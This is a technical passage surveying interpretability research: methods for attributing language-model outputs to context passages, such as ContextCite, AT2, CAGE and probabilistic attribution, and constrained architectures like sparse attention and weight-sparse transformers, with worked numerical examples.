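Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the term "contributive attribution" for identifying the passages that led a model to generate a statement. Corroborative attribution identifies passages that support or imply a statement, whether or not the model used them. For example, a retrieved article may support an answer that the model took from its training.

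People usually judge a model's citations by how well they support the sentences they accompany. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, also consider whether a better source was available. If a science-fiction script and a physics textbook both explain inertia, the textbook is the better citation, but a contributive method should still point to the script if the model relied on it.

Xu and colleagues also asked annotators to identify the source of each statement in 1,200 responses from four language models. The annotators attributed 87.0% of statements to the retrieved passages, 9.3% to earlier parts of the response, 3.1% to the model's own knowledge and 0.6% to the user's question. But they could judge only from the texts, and the guidelines told them to attribute a fact to the model's own knowledge only if none of the texts contained it. The 3.1% therefore excludes facts that the model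 already knew but a passage also stated.

Albarede, Moreno and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens*, call a citation faithful only if the document is in the context, supports the statement and causally influenced it. Their method labels each document with a short identifier. As the model writes each word of the answer, the method reads the model's score for each identifier as a possible next token. Fine-tuning reduces the model's preference for certain identifiers and positions. The method adds little delay, but testing for influence requires changing the context. The scores may track relevance more than influence, because the idea comes from earlier work that used such scores to rank documents by relevance to a query.

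### Random removals and a sparse fit

ContextCite, a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, attributes a model's response to the $d$ passages of its context, which are usually sentences. Let $v$ be a list of $d$ zeros and ones, where a one keeps the passage and a zero removes it, and let $f(v)$ be the probability of the original response given the remaining passages.

1. Draw $n$ random lists $v_1, \dots, v_n$, so that each passage is kept or removed with equal probability.
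2. For each list, delete the passages marked zero and record $f(v_i)$.
3. Convert each probability to $g(v_i) = \ln \frac{f(v_i)}{1 - f(v_i)}$, its logit, which can take any value and therefore suits a linear formula better.
4. Find the intercept $b$ and weights $w$ that minimize

$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( g(v_i) - b - w \cdot v_i \right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|.$$

The weight $w_j$ is the score of passage $j$. The LASSO penalty in the second term sets many weights to exactly zero.

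In step 2, the model processes the original response in a single run instead of generating a new one, and $f(v_i)$ is the product of the probabilities it gives to the response's tokens. For attributing a single sentence, $f(v_i)$ is the product of only that sentence's token probabilities, so the same runs can serve for every sentence.

In the Baltimore regression, the weather determined which days were hot, and the correlation between neighbouring days made their separate weights imprecise. Here the experimenter chooses which passages to remove at random, so the inputs are uncorrelated apart from chance correlations, which are typically about 0.18 in size with 32 removals. Even if two passages occur together in every real prompt, half of the random lists keep one and remove the other.

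Random removal alone doesn't make the weights unique. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use 32 removals to attribute the language model Llama-3-8B's answer about the weather in Antarctica to a context of 98 sentences. An unpenalized fit would have 99 unknowns and 32 equations, so infinitely many sets of weights would fit perfectly. Adding the penalty makes the problem solvable, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter.

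There is evidence for the assumption that only a few sentences matter and that their effects add up. Cohen-Wang and colleagues called a sentence relevant if excluding it changed the probability of a statement by a factor of at least two. In news summaries and answers to questions, few sentences were relevant even when the context was long. Two sentences accounted for most of the Antarctic answer, and removing both changed the logit by nearly the sum of the changes from removing each alone. The method works less well when effects don't add up.

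### Two passages that state the same fact

Suppose two passages state the same fact, and the model's answer has a probability of 0.9 if at least one is present and 0.1 if neither is. When both are in the context, removing one leaves the probability at 0.9, because the model can use the other. Leave-one-out therefore gives each passage a score of zero, although the answer depends on having at least one of them.

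Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this result. A passage's Shapley value is its contribution averaged over every possible order of adding the passages. The passage added first raises the probability by 0.8, and the one added after it contributes nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.4.

If all four combinations are equally common, a linear fit to the probabilities without a penalty also gives each passage 0.4, with an intercept of 0.3. The table compares the fit's predictions with the actual probabilities, both for this case and for one where the answer needs both passages.

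| Passages present | Either is enough: actual | Fit | Both are needed: actual | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| One | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The prediction of 1.1 can't be a probability. Fitting logits instead would bring it down to 0.96, but the fit would still be wrong elsewhere, giving 0.75 instead of 0.9 when one passage is present. The misfit reveals an interaction, meaning that the effect of one passage depends on whether the other is there. The exact formula is

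$$f(v) = 0.1 + 0.8\,v_1 + 0.8\,v_2 - 0.8\,v_1 v_2,$$

and no choice of linear weights can reproduce the product $v_1 v_2$.

The weights alone don't show whether two passages duplicate each other or the answer needs both. The fit and the Shapley values give each passage 0.4 in either case, but removing one passage eliminates the answer only when both are needed. With both passages present, the fit's prediction is too high if they duplicate each other and too low if both are needed, so its errors distinguish the two cases.

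Shapley values and the linear fit agree here only because there are two passages. With five copies of the fact, the Shapley value of each is 0.8/5 = 0.16. In the linear fit, a copy matters only when random removal deletes the other four, which happens one time in 16, so its weight is 0.8/16 = 0.05. All five copies are missing in only one removal out of 32 on average. A sample of 32 removals has a 36% chance of never removing all five, and every copy would then get a score of zero.

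### Checking the scores

Researchers use two standard checks of attribution scores. The top-$k$ log-probability drop removes the $k$ passages with the highest scores and measures

$$\ln f(\text{all passages}) - \ln f(\text{all but the top } k).$$

A larger drop is better. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) evaluates the scores of all the passages. Computing it involves removing new random sets of passages and adding up the scores of those kept each time. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response, so it equals 1 when the two rankings match perfectly.

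With two redundant passages, the top-1 drop is zero whatever the scores are, while the top-2 drop is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. Over the four combinations of keeping or removing each passage, scores of 0.4 and 0.4 have an LDS of 0.82, and scores of 0.8 and 0 have an LDS of 0.58. The LDS is therefore higher when the credit is shared. But equal scores also have an LDS of 0.82 when both passages are needed, so the LDS doesn't distinguish that case from redundancy.

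*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) applied both checks to four methods on questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that combine several documents, and news summaries. Across these tasks and three language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, ContextCite's LDS ranged from 0.77 to 0.97. The LDS of TokenShapley, which compares the model's internal vectors for the response and the context, ranged from 0.11 to 0.56.

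The checks in this comparison favour some methods over others. As Trinh and colleagues point out, the LDS tests whether scores predict the effects of random removals, which is what ContextCite fits them to do. The top-1 drop favours leave-one-out, and no method can beat exact leave-one-out on that check. High scores show that a method predicts the effects of removals well, but this doesn't establish that removal is the right way to measure a passage's contribution.

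### Predicting removals from attention weights

ContextCite has to run new removals for every response. AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, runs them only on a training set and learns to predict their effects from attention weights. Let $a_{\ell h}(j)$ be the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to passage $j$, summed over the passage's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the response. The score is

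$$w_j = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(j).$$

Each head has one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$, which stays the same for every text. Training fits these coefficients so that the scores predict the effects of random removals. Scoring a new response then requires only the attention weights and this sum.

Heads need separate coefficients because they attend to different words. In one example, the small language model Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about the shortest field goal in an American football match. One head in layer 19 puts large weights on "27", "21" and "25", the distances given in the answer, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attend to seemingly unrelated words.

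*Learning to Attribute with Attention* reports that AT2 performed about as well as methods that run many removals for each example, with several times less computation, both in attributing responses to provided documents and in attributing them to the model's own intermediate reasoning. Pruning unimportant passages with AT2 also improved answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents. These results support using attention weights as evidence of influence after calibrating them against removals, even though raw attention is unreliable as an importance score.

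The coefficients are harder to interpret. Random removal makes the passages uncorrelated, but not the heads, many of which may attend to the same passages. If two heads always had identical attention, the data would determine only the sum of their coefficients. AT2's scores also add up across passages, so it has the same difficulty with redundancy as ContextCite.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the idea to image regions. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads gives 1,152 attention values for each pair of a region and a stretch of text. The method averages attention over each region instead of summing it, so a region doesn't get a high value just for being large. It learns only from cases where the model answered correctly, which could make it less reliable for explaining the model's mistakes.

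### Influence through the model's own text

When a response repeats a fact from the prompt, removing the original sentence from the prompt may barely change the final answer. Similarly, blocking attention to one reasoning step may have little effect when a later step repeats its result.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a method called CAGE. It first uses some existing attribution method to score how strongly each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence, including generated ones. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total, so that the scores for each generated sentence sum to one. These numbers form a matrix $A$, with a row of zeros for each sentence of the prompt. Adding up the influence along all paths gives

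$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}.$$

The series ends after finitely many terms because influence only runs forward in the text.

For example, suppose the first generated sentence depends on two prompt sentences with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose the final answer depends directly on those prompt sentences with weights of 0.1 and 0.3, and on the first generated sentence with a weight of 0.6.

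| Prompt sentence | Direct influence | Through the generated sentence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.36 |

Counting only direct influence would rank the second prompt sentence above the first. The calculation resembles attention rollout, but it follows influence from sentence to sentence instead of from layer to layer.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying attribution methods on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. On arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added, they measured coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE raised coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. With a method that replaces sentences one at a time, it raised coverage on the 4-billion-parameter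 Qwen model from 0.191 to 0.442.

Coverage assumes that the model used every original sentence of the problem, and about equally, so it is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness. A second test replaced more and more of the prompt's sentences, starting with the highest-scored, and measured the area under the curve of the output's probability. A smaller area means influential sentences ranked higher. CAGE did better on average in all 120 comparisons, which covered two versions of this test on the arithmetic problems and two other data sets, but the gains varied widely. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the area fell from 0.305 to 0.230 in one comparison and from 0.185 to 0.184 in another.

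Walker and Ewetz argue that both restrictions on $A$ are needed, because without them values can explode or cancel out along the paths. Their tests support this mainly for sentence replacement. On 100 inputs to the same model, dropping the condition on the sums worsened the area from 0.186 to 0.212 with sentence replacement, but improved it slightly, from 0.351 to 0.346, with a method based on attention and gradients.

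The restrictions also discard information. A sentence that made the output less probable gets no negative score. A generated sentence that hardly depends on the context still passes all of its credit back to the prompt. If removing one prompt sentence lowers the generated sentence's log-probability by only 0.01 and removing another lowers it by 0.03, CAGE gives them shares of 0.25 and 0.75, just as it would for drops of 1 and 3.

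### Averaging over replacement tokens

Deleting or blanking text can leave a prompt that the model would rarely receive. For example, if a context introduces Marie Curie and continues "She moved to Paris", deleting the introduction removes the facts it stated and also leaves "She" without a referent.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, keep the length of the prompt and average over what could have stood at one position. Let $r$ be the response, $p$ the prompt with its actual token $t$ at that position, and $p'$ the same prompt with $t'$ there instead. Their score is

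$$A = \ln \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{t'} B(t')\, P(r \mid p')},$$

where $B(t')$ is the probability that the token would be $t'$, given the rest of the prompt. A language model only gives probabilities for the next token, so the method obtains $B$ by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of $t'$ after the earlier tokens by the probability of the later tokens after $t'$, and divides by the sum of these products over the vocabulary.

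Suppose the response has a probability of 0.9 with the actual token and 0.1 with any other. If the rest of the prompt makes the actual token 50% probable, the response's average probability over possible tokens is 0.5 and the score is $\ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59$. If it makes the token 99% probable, the average is 0.892 and the score is 0.009, although replacing the token would still lower the response's probability from 0.9 to 0.1.

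The sum in the denominator of the score's definition is at least $B(t)\,P(r \mid p)$, so the score can never exceed $-\ln B(t)$. A token that the rest of the prompt makes predictable therefore always has a score near zero or below. Shilpika and colleagues found that near-zero scores mostly occurred at positions where few tokens were plausible, which the bound partly explains for any model. They treat the exceptions, most common in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, as signs of incomplete training. The bound also means that a word in a repeated fact can get a low score for two reasons, because the other copy both makes the word predictable and supplies the information.

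A negative score means other tokens would on average have made the response more probable. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a rambling response to a prompt with the labels "Passage" and "Question", and part of the word "Passage" had a negative score. Replacing "Passage" with "Sentence" led to a more coherent answer.

The evidence is limited to seven prompts and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Shilpika and colleagues compared the method with five others on six of these models, and it usually did better than the others or came close on four measures of faithfulness. The method has no settings to adjust, so they suggest using it to tune faster methods. Extending the exact sum to a whole passage would be impractical because the number of possible replacements grows exponentially with the number of tokens.

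### What the methods cost

The compute each method needs depends mainly on how many times the model has to process the text. The table's figures are for a context of 98 sentences and a response of ten sentences, except those for probabilistic attribution, which are for a prompt of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000.

| Method | Work done once | Runs for each new response |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | None | 2⁹⁸, about 3 × 10²⁹ |
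| Probabilistic attribution | None | 2.5 million |
| CAGE with sentence replacement | None | About 107 |
| Leave-one-out | None | 98 |
| ContextCite, as in the Antarctic example | None | 32 |
| AT2 | Removals on a training set | At most one, to obtain attention weights |

Comparing the number of runs understates the difference in computation between leave-one-out and ContextCite, because ContextCite's runs contain only half of the context on average. If each run scores all later sentences at once, CAGE needs one run for every sentence of the prompt and every sentence of the response except the last. Its matrix calculation adds little computation. Shilpika and colleagues suggest summing only over the most probable tokens, which would greatly reduce the computation their method needs.

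AT2 is worthwhile when there are many responses to attribute, since the same training serves all of them. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* calls the extra computation needed to read attention weights negligible because the model computes them anyway. But fast implementations of attention often don't store the full matrix of weights, so obtaining them may require recomputing part of the run. AT2 also needs access to the model's internals, whereas ContextCite needs only the probability of a given response.

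### When the model already knows the answer

A fact the model learned in training acts like another copy of that fact, but removing passages from the context doesn't remove it. Suppose the model in the two-passage example had also learned the fact in training and gave the answer a probability of 0.9 even with both passages removed. Leave-one-out, Shapley values and the linear fit would all give both passages a score of zero, the same as an irrelevant passage.

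Trinh and colleagues taught facts to LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B by fine-tuning them on cybersecurity texts, then attributed the models' answers to passages of the context. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions asked without context from 42.2% to 76.6% for LLaMA3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B. Each of their 1,987 questions came with six passages, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from other texts.

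One study compared each method's ranking of passages before and after fine-tuning, using an overlap score that is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top positions. The scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average, so for some methods the rankings before and after fine-tuning were barely more alike than random ones. Part of the difference may be instability unrelated to the new knowledge. Fine-tuning a model on unrelated texts and repeating the comparison would show how much.

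Trinh and colleagues consider these changes a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the fact. But their criterion concerns the knowledge in a passage, whereas contributive attribution measures how much its text affects the output. If the model no longer needs the passage, that effect is smaller, and a score that stayed the same would be wrong. However, someone could discard the passage because of its low score, even though a reader may need it to verify the answer.

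They also tried to use the scores to tell which passages came from the fine-tuning texts. The best result was 52% correct, against 50% for guessing. This is unsurprising because they kept only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without context and the original model did not. The fine-tuned model therefore needed neither kind of passage to answer them.

Their tests of the original models show redundancy between passages more directly. They measured how much of the accuracy gain from the full context remained with only the top-ranked passages, and how much disappeared when they removed those passages. Qwen3-32B kept the entire gain with the top three passages chosen by TracLLM, a method that tests passages both alone and by removal. It lost only 44% of the gain without them, because the other three passages could often supply the needed information. With only ContextCite's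 top passage, the same model kept 57% of the gain, but it lost only 7% without that passage.

Running the model once without any context helps to explain a low score. If the answer's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 without the context, but no single removal has much effect, the passages can probably substitute for one another. If it stays at 0.9, the model can produce the answer without the context, and removals can't show whether it also used a passage. One could then change the fact in the passage, for example from 1997 to 1998, and see whether the answer changes too. If it does, the passage can override what the model learned in training, but the model may not have relied on the passage when the two agreed.

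## Building constraints into learned weights

Developers can constrain the weights before training, hoping to make them readable without later tests such as cutting attention or removing passages. The argument is that constraints make weights unique and that unique weights are interpretable. The second premise is doubtful because the weights of an MTD model with a shared transition matrix can be unique and still miss a real effect.

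### One value vector for all heads

In an ordinary transformer layer, each head has its own value vectors, so averaging the heads' attention weights gives a number that the model never uses. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a forecasting model that Lim, Arık and colleagues published in 2021, gives all heads the same value vectors and averages their outputs. With $H$ heads, the result is

$$\frac1H \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_j \alpha^{(h)}_{ij} v_j = \sum_j \bar\alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \bar\alpha_{ij} = \frac1H \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha^{(h)}_{ij}.$$

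The average weight $\bar\alpha_{ij}$ is now exactly the number that multiplies the value vector of step $j$. The weights of the individual heads are still not unique. For example, two heads with weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) give the same output as two heads that both have (0.5, 0.5). If the context is long, the output may not determine the average either, by the null-space theorem.

Sharing the values also limits what the layer can compute. The autoregression with coefficients of 1.70 and −0.7225 needed two heads with different multipliers. If the heads share one multiplier, every coefficient is a positive weight times that multiplier, so all coefficients have the same sign however many heads there are. The complete model is more flexible because a recurrent network processes the series before the attention layer, but this also means that the vector at each step can contain information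 from other steps.

Lim and colleagues used the average weights to find recurring patterns, such as daily cycles in road traffic. These patterns are plausible, but finding them doesn't test whether a particular forecast depended on the steps with the largest weights.

### Longer value vectors

Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to remove the null space. They gave each of eight heads value vectors of 512 entries instead of the usual 64, and added the heads' outputs together instead of joining them end to end. Counting equations suggests that a head's output could then determine its weights for up to 512 tokens. In a trained classifier of film reviews, the null space was zero only for texts of up to about 380 tokens. They suggest that longer texts are more likely to contain words whose vectors are combinations of other words' vectors.

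The change barely reduced accuracy on ten text classification tasks. With each version at its best key size, the new design's accuracy ranged from 0.010 lower, on short film reviews, to 0.008 higher, on sentence pairs. It needs eight times as many parameters in its value matrices, about 2.1 million instead of 262,000. The approach also scales badly. For 100,000 tokens, both the value vectors and the token vectors they come from would need about 100,000 entries, so a single head's value matrix would have about 10 billion parameters.

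Bhardwaj and colleagues leave their design's effect on explanations to future work. The design makes a head's weights recoverable from its output, but later layers may still not use that output.

### Lags in neural forecasting models

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) build lags into the transformer's input in *Distributed Lag Transformer based on Time-Variable-Aware Learning for Explainable Multivariate Time Series*. Their model, DLFormer, combines an embedding based on distributed lags with a learning mechanism meant to capture how each past variable influences later outcomes. They report state-of-the-art accuracy on ten datasets and describe the resulting insights as robust and interpretable. Labelling inputs by variable and lag makes clear what a weight at the input refers to, but it doesn't make the weight unique, and later layers can still combine the labelled inputs.

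Barić and Horvatić's forecasting model avoids later mixing by computing a coefficient for each series and lag, multiplying it by the observation, and adding up the products. Each coefficient is a mask value between 0 and 1 times a signed amplitude. Only the full coefficient has a definite meaning, and Barić and Horvatić interpret that.

As with Mamba's implicit weights, the forecasts don't determine these coefficients uniquely, because the coefficients can vary with the data. Barić and Horvatić report that their model recovers stable patterns with competitive accuracy on simulated data with known interactions. This is better evidence than a plausible plot, but it applies only to processes like those they simulated.

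### Priors that favour a fixed decay

Antolin-Diaz and Rubio-Ramírez use a softer constraint. They estimate attention autoregressions with a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters chosen before seeing the data. At the centre of this prior, the matrix $F$ is zero, so the attention weights are constant, and the preference for lag $\ell$ is $-\eta \log \ell$. The softmax then gives

$$\alpha_\ell = \frac{\ell^{-\eta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{L} j^{-\eta}}.$$

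With $\eta = 1.5$ and 12 lags, the weights start at 0.489, 0.173 and 0.094 and fall to 0.012 at the last lag. Another part of the prior pulls the sum of the lag matrices towards a diagonal matrix, in which each series depends only on its own past. The data can move the estimates away from all of these values.

The forecast comparison varied the number of heads, the length of the vectors and the tightness of the prior, and measured the error in forecasting GDP, averaged over horizons of one to eight quarters. The versions that beat an autoregression with constant coefficients had short vectors, fewer than 12 heads and volatility that changes over time. Holding the attention weights closer to constant also helped, so the gains seem to come from fewer dimensions and from modelling volatility rather than from attention that shifts with the data.

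The method is also practical. For 15 series, drawing 5,000 samples of the parameters took 2.9 minutes, compared with 0.064 minutes for an autoregression with constant coefficients and 12.5 days for one whose coefficients drift freely.

However, a prior can't make the weights identifiable from the data. If two sets of parameters give the same forecasts, their relative probability stays what it was in the prior, however much data there is. For example, for the series with coefficients of 1.70 and −0.7225, a pair of heads with weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) can give the same forecasts as a pair with weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). If $\eta = 1.5$ and the prior gives all lag preferences and multipliers a standard deviation of 1, the first pair has 3.1 times the prior density of the second. If the standard deviation of the lag preferences is doubled, the second pair has 2.9 times the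 prior density of the first.

This problem is worst in the models that the forecast comparison favours, whose weights are nearly constant. With exactly constant weights, we can replace each head's weights with a mixture of all the heads' weights and adjust the multipliers to compensate. The $H$ mixtures have $H^2$ coefficients, and each mixture's coefficients must sum to one, which leaves $H(H-1)$ free directions, or 12 for four heads. These changes don't affect the lag matrices, so the lag matrices are safer to interpret than the weights of any one head.

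### Removing most attention links

Some developers constrain language models by penalizing attention links. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, describes an earlier use of this idea in SPARTAN, a model that predicts how objects behave. SPARTAN's developers penalized the number of links during training while keeping the prediction loss equal to that of an unpenalized model.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, applied the method to language models that had already finished their original training. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so they added a gate for each pair of positions. The gate is open with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$, and a closed gate sets the weight to zero after the softmax. Training then solves

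$$\min \sum_{i,j} \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{prediction loss} \le \tau,$$

with the sum taken over all attention layers. They set the limit $\tau$ at 3.50 for GPT-2, whose original loss was 3.48, and at 2.29 for OLMo-7B, whose original loss was 2.25. These limits allow perplexity to rise by about 2% and 4%. Only 0.22% of attention links remained active in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo-7B.

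Sparsity can make attention weights unique without longer value vectors. Suppose two sets of weights each have at most $k$ nonzero weights and give the same output. Their difference has at most $2k$ nonzero entries and lies in the null space of the value matrix. If any $2k$ value vectors are linearly independent, the difference must be zero. In OLMo-7B, whose value vectors have 128 entries, this argument can work for up to 64 nonzero weights at a position. Without this limit, a context of 512 tokens would leave a null space of at least 384 dimensions.

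But a closed gate doesn't remove all of a token's influence, because the softmax still includes its score in the denominator. Suppose a GPT-2 head, where $\sqrt{d_k} = 8$, has a context of 64 tokens, and one token has a dot product of 8 with the query while the other 63 have −8. Almost certainly, only that token's gate is open, and its weight is $e / (e + 63e^{-1}) = 0.105$. If the other dot products fall to −16, the same link is open but its weight rises to 0.242. The head's output more than doubles because of tokens that a map of active links would leave out.

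Draye and colleagues then used activation patching to find the smallest circuits (sets of components that together perform a task) that account for at least 90% of a model's preference for the correct answer. The sparse models' circuits had up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections. These circuits explain the sparse models, though not necessarily the originals. In a toy network that adds two-digit numbers, the dense and sparse versions both got the sum right but had very different attention patterns.

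Part of their analysis also relies on cross-layer transcoders, which approximate a model's feedforward networks with sums of recognizable features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests these transcoders on a toy model with a known mechanism. The transcoders can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that matches the model's behaviour but hides how it works.

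### Transformers with mostly zero parameters

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) constrained the parameters instead of the attention weights. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero. Sparsity also rules out most rewritings of the queries and keys that leave the attention scores unchanged, because inserting an arbitrary invertible matrix would fill in the zeros. Reordering or rescaling their entries is still possible.

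The researchers built 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct choice. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code.

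One circuit decides whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. The first feedforward network marks each opening quotation mark with two signals, one for being a quotation mark and one for its type. A later attention head uses the first signal in its keys, so the final position attends to the opening mark, and the second in its values, which pass on the type. The circuit has 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and nine connections. In general, freezing everything outside a circuit preserved performance on its task, while removing the circuit severely damaged that performance.

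Sparse models are easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues estimate that they require 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability. They consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way. At a fixed size, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions.

In a follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether individual parameters have explanations that hold across all text. They removed one nonzero parameter at a time and had a language model write a rule for where the predictions changed, such as "at the words *import* and *from*". A rule passed if restoring the parameter only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

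Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested rules that describe when a parameter matters, but not what it computes. On new text, the rules passed reliably for 15.0% of the sampled nonzero parameters in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in a second sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training therefore helps, but most nonzero parameters still lack a rule that passes reliably. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have explanations, but they count the parameters that are zero. The sample came from feedforward layers, so it gives no direct evidence about attention.

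### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the comparison using models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, which looked interpretable. But some circuits didn't match the model they came from.

In one task, the model reads a clause about a named person and continues with "he" or "she". In the full model, a head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The extracted circuit has no queries or keys, so the same head spreads its attention evenly. The circuit still predicts the right pronoun because the head's remaining value channels respond strongly only to names. The circuit is small, readable and accurate, but its attention weights don't match the full model's.

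Another task mentions two people, and the pronoun must match the first. In the examples Drori used to find circuits, the two always had different genders, so choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second person also worked. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the 77 circuits that had performed well on the original examples gave it a probability near zero. Those circuits relied on a shortcut that can't explain the full model's behaviour.

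Drori blames the method used to extract circuits, not sparse training itself. He also set removed components to zero instead of their average, which made the circuits smaller, but he thinks it may have made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing components with their averages is also an imperfect test.

### Why unique weights can mislead

The argument for constrained models fails because a unique solution isn't necessarily interpretable. Suppose a forecaster fits a single head with constant weights to the autoregression that needs two heads. The fitted coefficients can't have opposite signs, so the best fit puts essentially all the weight on lag 1, with a multiplier of 0.987. This solution is unique and explains 97.4% of the variance, compared with 98.8% for the correct model. But it leaves out lag 2 and wrongly implies that the effect of a shock fades from the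 start, when it actually grows first.

Even if every constraint is true, later layers can change what a weight means. Let a head give today's observation a weight of 0.7 and yesterday's a weight of 0.3. If the next layer averages the head's outputs for today and yesterday, the result is

$$0.35\,x_t + 0.5\,x_{t-1} + 0.15\,x_{t-2}.$$

Yesterday's observation now has the largest effect, although its weight in the head is less than half of today's. Making the head's weights unique doesn't fix this mismatch, because the change happens outside the head.

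Supporters of constrained models can reply that a simple model is useful even when it is slightly wrong, because people can check it. For example, the single-head forecaster clearly implies that lag 2 doesn't matter. Adding that lag without restricting its sign would cut the error variance by more than half, showing that it does matter.

Gao and colleagues checked a language model in a similar way. One of its circuits determines whether a list in Python code needs one or two closing brackets. A head with nearly equal attention weights averages a signal for open brackets over the context, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, which correctly indicates a nested list. Among 20 tokens, the same two brackets give only 0.1, so the model should treat a long nested list as flat. An unmatched bracket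 in an earlier comment should cause the opposite error. The full model made both errors, and dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists. A heat map of the averaging head would show nearly equal weights, which are not enough to predict either error.

This reply is convincing for small models, but it relies on the weights being simple rather than unique. A unique set of weights over 100,000 tokens would be no easier to check than any other. The check must also be able to expose a wrong explanation. Drori's circuits passed the accuracy test used to select them, and their flaws showed up only on new prompts and in a comparison with the full model's attention. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, which would make such checks much harder.

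Checking a constrained model also doesn't show how an unconstrained one works. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model together with maps between its internal vectors and those of an existing dense model. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and transferred the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write the other type. A similar edit to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.
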